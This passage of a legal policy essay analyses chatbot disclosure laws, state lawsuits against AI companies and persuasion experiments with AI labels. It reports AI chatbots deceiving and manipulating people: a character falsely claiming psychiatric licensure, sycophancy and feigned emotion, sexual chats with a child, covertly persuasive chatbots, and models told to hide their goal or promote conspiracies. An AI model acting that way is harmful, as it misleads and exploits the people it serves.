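California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, has an advantage over SB 1001 because injured users can enforce it themselves. In December 2026, Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reported a suit that invokes "California's new chatbot law", presumably SB 243. The mother, Nadeze Connelly, says her nine-year-old daughter used PolyBuzz, a role-playing app, for sexually explicit conversations. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a YouTube advertisement allegedly led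 the girl to the app, which she could download without seeing any age restriction. The case is too new to have an outcome. As reported, it is about sexual content and missing age checks, neither of which a bot notice would have fixed.

Future suits may follow the same pattern, because a plaintiff has to show an injury. The statute gives the right to sue only to someone who "suffers injury in fact", although Innovation & Tech Today tells businesses that users can sue without showing actual harm. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) predicts extensive litigation over what that phrase covers. A user who paid for a companion she believed was human could cite the money she spent, but one who merely missed a notice and was never fooled would have a harder time showing injury. Private enforcement will probably favour cases of serious harm, where a missing notice is likely to be one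 of the smaller complaints.

SB 1119, California's new law on children and chatbots, may make violations easier to find. Eichen and Leong note that it requires independent audits of companion chatbots that children may use, so finding violations will not depend entirely on a child or parent noticing a problem.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to AI companion companies to tell them that the state's law had taken effect and to remind them of their duties. Her letters did not accuse any company of a violation. The January 2026 National Law Review article also covers Maine's chatbot law and Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, but describes no cases under either. Maine's law was then only a few months old, so its record should not be compared with SB 1001's.

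### What 10,000 undisclosed conversations would cost

Suppose an insurer's chatbot, Emma, holds 10,000 sales conversations without a bot notice, and California proves everything that SB 1001 requires. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the insurer would owe $25 million. SB 243 exempts business chatbots like Emma. If a companion app failed to give a required notice in 10,000 conversations, damages under SB 243 at $1,000 per violation would total $10 million. Both totals assume that each conversation is one violation, which may be wrong.

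Innovation & Tech Today notes that a court could count violations of SB 243 per chatbot, per user or per visit. If 4,000 people made 10,000 visits to one noncompliant chatbot, the court could count 1, 4,000 or 10,000 violations.

| What counts as a violation | Number | At $2,500 each | At $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | 10,000 | $25 million | $10 million |
| Each user | 4,000 | $10 million | $4 million |
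| Each chatbot | 1 | $2,500 | $1,000 |

*People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973) supports counting one violation per user, at least when the state is suing. The state accused an encyclopedia company of misleading people at their doors, and the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who had heard misrepresentations, however many that person had heard. The case concerned the state's false-advertising law, which has the same $2,500 maximum as SB 1001, so a court could easily follow it for SB 1001. It would be a weaker guide to SB 243, under which each injured user sues for her own damages. A user who returned to a companion app a hundred times could argue for $100,000, while the company would answer that she suffered one injury.

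The $2,500 figure is also a maximum. Judges set the amount based on factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much the defendant can afford. If a judge counted 4,000 customers and set the penalty at $50 each, the insurer would owe $200,000. SB 243's $1,000 is a minimum, and a user who proves greater losses can recover more.

The maximum penalty also depends on what triggers the duty to disclose. Utah's general rule applies only when a customer asks, so if 200 of Emma's customers asked and got a false answer, the maximum would be $500,000. New York's maximum is $15,000 a day, so a companion app that gave no notices for 30 days could be fined up to $450,000, regardless of how many conversations it had held.

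### States sue under older laws

State attorneys general have started suing chatbot companies, mostly under statutes that don't mention bots. Kentucky announced a suit against Character Technologies, the company in *Garcia*, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges violations of its consumer-protection and privacy laws and seeks penalties, the company's profits and a permanent court order. Some counts rest on a data-protection act that took effect eight days earlier, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

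One of Kentucky's allegations is close to a bot disclosure claim. The state alleges that the company failed to tell parents and children that its characters could assure children they were real. Kentucky isn't among the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, so it is arguing that this omission was deceptive under general consumer law. If a court agrees, the company would in effect have had a duty to disclose without a chatbot statute requiring it. Because that duty would depend on proof that the omission misled people, it would be easier to defend under *Zauderer* than a notice rule that applies even when nobody is confused.

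Pennsylvania sued the same company on 1 May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act over "Emilie", a user-created character. According to Dechert's summary of the complaint, Emilie claims seven years of psychiatric practice, says it is licensed in Pennsylvania and gives a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character more than 45,000 times by mid-April. A notice that Emilie was software might have made users doubt these claims, but the state could challenge them without a disclosure statute.

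Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has demanded information from AI companies he accuses of marketing chatbots to vulnerable people as mental health aids, according to National Law Review.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) predicts that the suit will give other plaintiffs a model to follow. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share long identical passages.

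The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a count about testing autonomous agents. The Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) describes the suits as based on state consumer-protection laws. Of the eight, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion-chatbot laws, and none is in effect yet.

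These suits do touch on persuasion. The states cite ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people into using ChatGPT more. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company's products of "pretending to be their fake friend". A notice that ChatGPT is a bot would not resolve this complaint, since its users generally know that already.

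OpenAI's public reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer newsletter report, lists parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. OpenAI did not raise the First Amendment in that reply, though a company would normally save that argument for court. A First Amendment defence would be weak against the main claim, because a business has no constitutional right to mislead customers about its product. It would be stronger against the claims about flattery and feigned emotion, which concern what the chatbot writes. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open whether such output is protected.

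Using general consumer law therefore has a constitutional advantage for the states as well as a practical one. If they win on claims about OpenAI's marketing, they will have protected listeners without asking a court to decide whether AI output is speech. Such a win would not test the disclosure statutes.

### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has investigated companion chatbots while discouraging states from regulating AI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, opened an inquiry into how these chatbots affect children and teenagers. Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* explains that the agency ordered seven companies to describe how they test for harm, approve characters and make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies,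 which does not require a law-enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse the companies of breaking any law.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that treats many state AI laws as obstacles. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

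That theory fits bot notices badly, because a notice law adds a true sentence to the chatbot's answers without changing them. The order's concern about forced disclosure is a more serious threat because it supports the companies' position on compelled speech. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and the task force would still have to persuade a judge that the notice requirement was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law.

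Federal officials have also intervened before a bill became law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leadership to oppose HB 286, a bill on safety and child-protection plans from developers of advanced models. Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* reported that by May the Justice Department had joined a suit to block state regulation. A legislature considering a bot notice law now has to weigh the cost of fighting the federal government as well as the industry.

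The executive order asked for a proposal for a federal law to replace conflicting state ones, but said it should not override state protections for children. That makes notices for minors politically safer than a rule like Maine's, which covers every consumer. States have resisted federal preemption. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, and seven of the eight who sued OpenAI the following October were Republicans. Their suits are also hard to target for a task force set up to attack AI laws, since most of the claims rest on consumer statutes that apply to every business.

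## What experiments show about AI persuasion and AI labels

A state defending a bot notice would have no enforcement cases to cite, so it would have to rely mostly on experiments to prove that AI persuasion does real harm and, under *Central Hudson*, that the notice directly reduces that harm. Researchers have found strong evidence that AI systems can change people's minds, but much weaker evidence that an AI label makes any difference.

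### How well AI systems persuade

The most demanding test so far compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

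The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Nineteen professional canvassers moved opinions 6.9 points more than the control chat, which was 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

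The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also found the slower AI more human-like, although it persuaded them less. The AI's advantage therefore didn't come from seeming human, which is a reason to doubt that telling people they are talking to a bot would remove it.

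*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a single written message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

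These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. But a short-lived effect is enough for a seller who closes the deal during the chat.

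### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

A state can't treat changing someone's mind as a harm in itself, since the Supreme Court trusts people to weigh accurate information. The state has a better case for limiting AI systems if they persuade people with falsehoods. The 2025 experiments partly support this concern, because the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

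Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. They told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could both raise and lower belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened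 its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to make that case.

This is probably the best experimental evidence of harm, but it supports accuracy safeguards more than it supports bot notices. If Emma, the insurer's chatbot, invents an exclusion in a rival's policy, a customer who knows that Emma is software may still believe the claim.

### Persuasion in everyday use

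*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot use than most persuasion experiments, which pay people to sit through an argument. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

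Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The result weakens the case for a law based on the fear that everyday assistants will quietly change the electorate's views. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company slanted an assistant that millions of voters used, but a state would have to show that this was a real prospect. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion succeeding outside studies. This is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because a successful covert campaign might leave few traces.

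Emma's case is closer to the open conversation, because a customer who asks for a quote has started a discussion about buying insurance. But the participants argued about economic policy, and none of them had to spend money on the outcome, so the 21 points are not an estimate of what Emma could achieve.

### What a notice could change

Whether a bot notice works depends on its purpose. It may be meant to help the customer know whether she is dealing with a person or a machine, to help her choose whether to start the conversation, continue it or ask for a human, or to make her more resistant to what the chatbot says.

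A notice can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Suppose a customer reads that Emma is software, carries on because she wants a quote, and buys the policy Emma recommends. A researcher who measured only sales would call the notice a failure, but the customer had a correct belief and a real choice, even if the notice did not change how persuasive she found the pitch.

Experimenters have mostly studied whether AI labels help people resist persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average.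 This effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2 points either way.

The label did change beliefs about the source. Without a label, 39 per cent of participants thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed the message came from an AI. So people learned something they had not known and were persuaded just as much. However, the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors and described the AI as an expert, which may have cancelled out any distrust. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

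Results from live conversations are mostly similar. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Their confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Whether the researchers had called the AI an AI or an "expert" made no significant difference.

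Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran the closest test of a bot notice. In July 2026, just before the EU's notice duty took effect, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Their opinions moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for people who saw no label. But 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave almost none of them new information. The experiment can't show how a notice would affect someone who had mistaken the chatbot for a person.

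### When people believe they are talking to a human

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI was less persuasive when participants knew it was an AI. The final sample was 554 British and American participants with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. The AI debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with them. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

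The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would feel less threatened by a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. The gap may be partly an artefact, since the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, which could have left the most trusting participants in the supposed-human group. They did check that the excluded people had similar starting beliefs, ages and education.

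In the health experiment, Ballot's team compared an honest AI label with a false claim to be human, whereas a general notice law would add a label where there had been none. The researchers who studied policy messages also compared the label with no label. If the insurer presents Emma as a human agent, the false claim is the better comparison. The health experiment therefore gives more support to a ban on impersonating humans than to a notice on every chatbot. That support is limited because Boissin and colleagues found no such gap using a similar method on different topics.

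An older sales experiment found a much larger effect. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When the chatbot said it was a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

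A state should be careful about citing that figure now. The calls followed a rigid script, and customers who knew they were talking to a bot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Modern chatbots may not give that impression. The drop was also smaller among customers who already had experience with AI, and many more people do in 2026. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the drop, so a seller allowed to choose when to disclose can lose much less business.

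Earlier work on written messages had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and others in which disclosure had little effect. But people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes another set of experiments, in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from an AI, so a label might help the persuader in some political settings.

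The results for images are different. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) found in two experiments that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is likely because a photograph persuades people by seeming to record a real event, and the label removes that reason for believing it. A written argument, by contrast, can be just as sound when a machine wrote it.

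### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed some participants the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and a command to conceal its goal. This cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. Participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

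All the groups knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the extra disclosure did more than reveal that somebody wanted to persuade them. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure had the effect. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose may put people off much more than a plain statement that it is meant to sell them something.

People can also become more resistant to persuasion without judging better. In the American experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with an AI about economic topics on which they disagreed with most academic economists. A strong warning that the AI might be politically biased reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, so more people kept views the researchers classed as misconceptions.

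None of these label experiments tested Senator Hertzberg's hope that people would judge a message by its source. That would require showing people both accurate and misleading pitches and checking whether the label helped them reject the misleading ones. The policy-message study asked people how accurate the message was, but the researchers had already removed the errors.

### The choice to leave

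The table shows how far each label experiment measured the three possible effects of a notice.

| Experiment | Belief about the source | Choice to talk or leave | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Disclosed to customers before the call | Disclosure shortened calls | Purchases fell by almost 80% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Measured directly | Not measured | None found for the AI label |
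| Boissin and colleagues | Inferred from written comments | Only drop-out from the study | None found |
| Ballot and colleagues | Doubters excluded from the human-label group | Not measured | AI label about half as effective as a human label |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Measured directly | Only after two compulsory rounds | None for the AI label; halved by disclosing intent |

The sales calls come closest to testing listeners' choice, because the customers hadn't agreed to sit through a conversation and could hang up. Disclosure made the calls substantially shorter, but the fall in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for hang-ups.

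The newer evidence is thin and mixed. People who knew the British chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). In the conspiracy experiment, 47.5 per cent of those assigned to an "expert" dropped out, compared with 42.7 per cent of those assigned to an AI. Neither result shows what customers would do if they could click a button to reach a human. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that British respondents were somewhat less willing to take part in outreach designed to persuade them. A similar drop in the United States was not statistically significant. Those answers concern persuasion rather than AI labels, and people do not always act as they say they would in surveys.

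Laboratory studies keep people in the conversation and then measure their opinions, so they miss much of what a notice might change. This helps explain how a notice could cut sales by 80 per cent in one experiment and have no effect in several others. It is only part of the explanation, because disclosure also reduced purchases among customers who stayed on the line, and better technology probably accounts for some of the difference. A company could settle much of this by showing a notice to a random half of its customers, offering everyone a human agent and counting how many switched.

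### Repeated reminders in companion chatbots

There is even less evidence for laws that require companion chatbots to give a notice every few hours. No published randomised trial seems to have tested whether repeated "I am not human" reminders reduce attachment, loneliness or time spent with the chatbot.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion article that such reminders could do harm. According to MSUToday's summary (2026), many users already know that their companion is software and confide in it anyway, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen an attachment, so reminders might increase dependency. Reminders might also sadden people who get comfort from a companion but regret that it isn't human. UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that the researchers fear a reminder could,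 in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite a young person's final message about wanting to join a chatbot.

The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* called the article a study, but the article is an argument based on other research. It gives legislators a reason to test reminders before requiring them, but it doesn't show that reminders harm anyone. One case can't show that a reminder caused a death, and the argument about confiding describes what users already do without reminders.

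Some independent evidence supports the claim that knowing the truth is not enough. PsyPost's *study finds users disclose more to ai chatbots introduced as human* reports that people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot presented as human, even when they knew it wasn't, though the effect was modest. If that holds for companions, the name, the voice and the displays of affection may influence users more than a written reminder every three hours. A state that wanted to reduce dependency would then have to show that its reminder reduces it more than users' own knowledge already does.

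## Whether a notice that says "this is an AI" would survive in court

Whether a bot notice would survive depends largely on the setting. Suppose a state requires the words "This is an AI" in four settings:

- An electronics retailer's chatbot must show them when a customer opens a sales chat.
- A companion chatbot must show them at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.
- A candidate's chatbot must show them when it begins talking to a voter.
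- A teacher who criticises her school board under a pseudonym, using a program that writes and publishes the posts, must show them on her account.

### Who the notice compels

FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target*, which opposes several state chatbot bills, accepts that the machine has no rights. But a required bot notice would still compel someone, even if software composes every reply, because the state would put the duty on the developer or on whoever deploys the chatbot. *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a slide presentation for Kentucky legislators, lists these two groups as affected by disclosure requirements.

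A company or person required to give the notice can object to it even if a judge decides that the chatbot's replies are nobody's speech. A San Jose judge took a similar view of personalised feeds for minors, calling them a "mirror" of users' own interests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. In the Colorado case on social media warnings, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado chose the level of scrutiny based on the statement the state required, not on what the companies usually publish (*Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

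### A retailer's sales chatbot

The retailer would first argue that the notice is not commercial speech, because a court would then be likely to apply strict scrutiny. In close cases, courts consider three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive for it. In the Colorado case, Judge William Martínez found that the required health statements met none. "This is an AI" arguably meets only the second, since it refers to a particular chatbot but advertises nothing, and few sellers would expect to profit from it.

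That argument would probably fail, because it would also exclude the sentence about court costs in *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court treated as a commercial disclosure. The *Bolger* factors are only guides, and Martínez relied first on common sense, reasoning that Colorado was making companies give opinions on a matter of social and scientific concern. A bot notice gives no opinion and appears during a sales pitch.

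The *Zauderer* test then requires the notice to be factual and uncontroversial. Martínez quoted another court's definition, under which a statement is uncontroversial if its truth is "not subject to good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute" and it is not part of "a live, contentious political or moral debate". People argue about AI's effect on jobs and whether it could be conscious, but not about whether a shop's chatbot is an AI. A judge who followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Berkeley phone case would not call the notice controversial merely because it mentions a controversial technology.

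The notice "This is an AI" may be misleading if a retailer's employee edits every reply before it goes out. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, note that rules are especially hard to write for combinations of humans and bots. The state could avoid the problem by exempting these combinations or by letting the retailer describe what the employee does.

The state's strongest interest is in preventing deception, and it could show deception fairly easily if the chatbot has a human name and photograph. In the policy-message experiment, an AI label did inform people, so the notice is a good fit if the state's stated goal is for customers to know they are dealing with an AI. The state would be unwise to promise that the notice will protect customers from sales pressure, because the same label did not make the message less persuasive.

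A one-line notice at the start of a chat is a small burden on the retailer's speech. The retailer might reply that it would lose sales, and cite the 2019 experiment with sales calls. But that evidence would also help the state, because if customers buy much less once they know they are talking to an AI, that fact matters to them.

The notice would very likely survive where a reasonable customer could mistake the chatbot for a person. It would probably survive elsewhere too, unless the Supreme Court limits *Zauderer* to cases of deception. Lamo and Calo are wary of bot disclosure laws in general, but a commercial one seems reasonable to them. They compare it to the federal rule that social media influencers must disclose when a company pays them.

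### A companion chatbot that repeats the notice

A companion chatbot spends most of its time chatting, telling stories or playing a character, none of which proposes a sale. The state might argue that the whole relationship is commercial because users give money or attention in return. Colorado made this argument about social media, and Martínez rejected it because newspapers also sell their contents, yet that doesn't make every article commercial speech.

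A federal appeals court came closer to Colorado's view in a case about health warnings on pornography websites. It treated the warnings as commercial speech because the sites' landing pages resembled "the entrance to a strip club". Martínez distinguished that case because social media companies curate what they show. Under the strip club comparison, a bot notice at the start of a companion app describes the product to someone about to use it, while a notice three hours into a story interrupts the performance. A judge could therefore apply *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* to the opening notice and strict scrutiny to the reminders.

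The state's interest in requiring the notice also changes during the conversation. At the beginning, the user may not know she is talking to an AI. By the second notice she has already been told, so the state has to rely on another interest, such as preventing dependence. No trials show that reminders prevent dependence, which would be a serious problem under *Central Hudson* and probably fatal under strict scrutiny.

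Reminders every three hours are much less intrusive than Colorado's half-hourly ones, and a user who chats for two hours would see only the opening notice. But an adult's right as a listener to receive a long interactive story without interruption still counts against three-hour reminders.

The opening notice would probably survive. The repeated notice for adults would more likely than not fail, although a judge who treats it as a product label could easily decide otherwise. A repeated notice for children has better odds, because the state has a compelling interest in their welfare and can argue that a child forgets the opening notice or never fully understood it. Colorado had the same interest and lost, but its required message was about contested science. A court could also block the repeated notice and leave the opening one in force.

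Longer warnings are less likely to survive in court. A statement that companion chatbots cause emotional dependence would probably fail the first half of the definition Martínez used, because researchers disagree in good faith about how often this happens and to whom. California's required statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is harder to classify. It is cautious enough to be almost certainly true, but it makes a company judge its own product. Lamo and Calo describe a federal appeals court ruling that rejected graphic cigarette warnings as "not warnings, but admonitions" against buying cigarettes. Another appeals court accepted such warnings. California's statement is a mild admonition, and a court could uphold it or strike it down.

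Social media cases may soon clarify this. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* describes a brief in which several attorneys general ask an appeals court to let Colorado's law take effect. NetChoice is challenging California's own warning label, and it sued over New York's on 13 November 2026, as Foster (2026) reports in *NetChoice Sues New York*. If the states lose because the science is unsettled, a plain bot notice should be safe. But NetChoice also argues more broadly that the government can't make services "act as a mouthpiece" for it, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. That argument could apply to any sentence a state requires, including "This is an AI".

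### A campaign's chatbot

The candidate's chatbot engages in political speech, so *Zauderer* does not apply. The state would ask for exacting scrutiny, which the Supreme Court used in *Citizens United* to uphold election disclosures. The campaign would ask for strict scrutiny and rely on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995).

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to give the name and address of the person responsible, and after a school official complained, the state fined her $100. She died before the case ended, but her estate won in the US Supreme Court by seven votes to two.

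Ohio had argued that voters judge a leaflet better when they know who wrote it. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that knowing the source can help readers, but held that a speaker's identity is "no different from other components of the document's content", which an author may include or leave out. He also compared anonymous writing to law exams, which professors may grade more reliably when they don't know the student's name. On that reasoning, whether a machine wrote a political message is also part of its content, and an AI label might lead a voter to wrongly dismiss a good argument.

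The state can't win just by arguing that voters would like to know. It would have to distinguish *McIntyre*, and it has three good arguments for doing so. First, a candidate's campaign already has to put its name on much of its advertising. Second, "This is an AI" reveals nobody's identity. Third, Stevens stressed that McIntyre had acted alone with modest resources, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added in a concurrence that a state might require identification "in other, larger circumstances".

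The third distinction is whether readers can tell what kind of source they are dealing with. Stevens quoted a New York court's remark that people who read unsigned leaflets "can see it is anonymous." They can then decide how much to trust the leaflet. A voter chatting with a fluent bot can't see that it is a bot, so trusting readers to judge a source is a reason to tell her.

Knowing that a speaker is an AI also matters to a voter in a way it may not matter to a shopper. If a volunteer spends twenty minutes discussing housing with her, she learns that somebody cares enough about the candidate to give up an evening. A chatbot can hold the same conversation with every voter in the district without anyone giving up an evening. The state could argue that the notice keeps voters from mistaking automated conversations for evidence of support, without claiming that it makes them harder to persuade.

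Whether a notice requirement fits the state's purpose depends on how the legislature defines the speech it covers. Lamo and Calo think that protecting elections could justify requiring notices from electioneering bots, but that a state would need another reason to require them for other political speech. They also point out that many political bots do harm through their numbers, for example by making a candidate look popular. Labeling each account would barely affect that harm. A label is much better suited to a private conversation with one voter.

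A short notice that applies only to campaigns and similar political committees would probably survive exacting scrutiny. But there is a substantial chance that a judge would apply strict scrutiny instead, as the judge in *Kohls* did to a label on an election parody. The campaign could then argue that the state should only forbid chatbots from pretending to be human, and it might well win.

### A private person's anonymous bot

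The teacher chose the position her program defends, even though she doesn't read every post. As the operator, she would have to display the notice, and unlike the retailer, she has convictions of her own. Her situation is very close to McIntyre's, so a judge would probably apply the test from that case, which required a law to be narrowly tailored to an "overriding state interest". Stevens called this exacting scrutiny, but it is stricter than the test of the same name in *Citizens United*.

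*Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article on California's bot law, overstates the effect of the notice when it argues that making a bot identify itself is akin to making a human speaker do so. Ohio's law would have shown the school district whom to retaliate against, while "This is an AI" shows the school board only how the teacher produces her posts. If only the notice were at stake, the state could argue that she was still anonymous.

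Enforcing a notice requirement threatens the anonymity of human speakers. Lamo and Calo imagine a politician who suspects that a hostile account is a bot and reports it to a prosecutor. To bring a case, the prosecutor has to find out who runs the account. If it belongs to a person who writes every word herself, she may have to reveal her name to prove it. The law would then expose a speaker who never had a duty to post the notice. *Everything Is Not Terminator* reports that a May 2018 letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly warned that California's bill would "unmask" the people behind bots.

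Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that a person accused of being a bot could usually show she was human by holding a conversation. Current chatbots can hold conversations too, so this no longer works. Platforms pose a danger as well as prosecutors, because a platform that wants to avoid disputes may delete any account accused of being a bot. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* warns that careless labelling laws could lead to the removal of lawful human speech and silence less powerful communities.

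The state's interests are weak compared with these burdens. In *McIntyre*, the Supreme Court held that informing voters was not enough to justify Ohio's disclosure requirement, and that preventing fraud did not justify it either because other laws already punished false campaign statements. A state worried about the volume of automated posts could cap their number without requiring labels.

The notice itself would heavily burden some speakers. Lamo and Calo cite @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts storylines and may or may not be automated. If an artist wants readers to wonder whether a human is behind an account, a label destroys the work. The artist has no other way to create that doubt, whereas a retailer can advertise in many ways.

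A notice law that covered private individuals would probably fail, at least as applied to the teacher or the artist. The state's best argument is that the notice is narrow, since nobody has tested whether *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995) protects the right to withhold a fact that identifies no one. The state could also cite Justice Scalia's dissent in that case, where he pointed out that every state except California had some form of law against anonymous campaign literature, though the Court struck down Ohio's law anyway.

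### The same notice judged only by the speaker's interests

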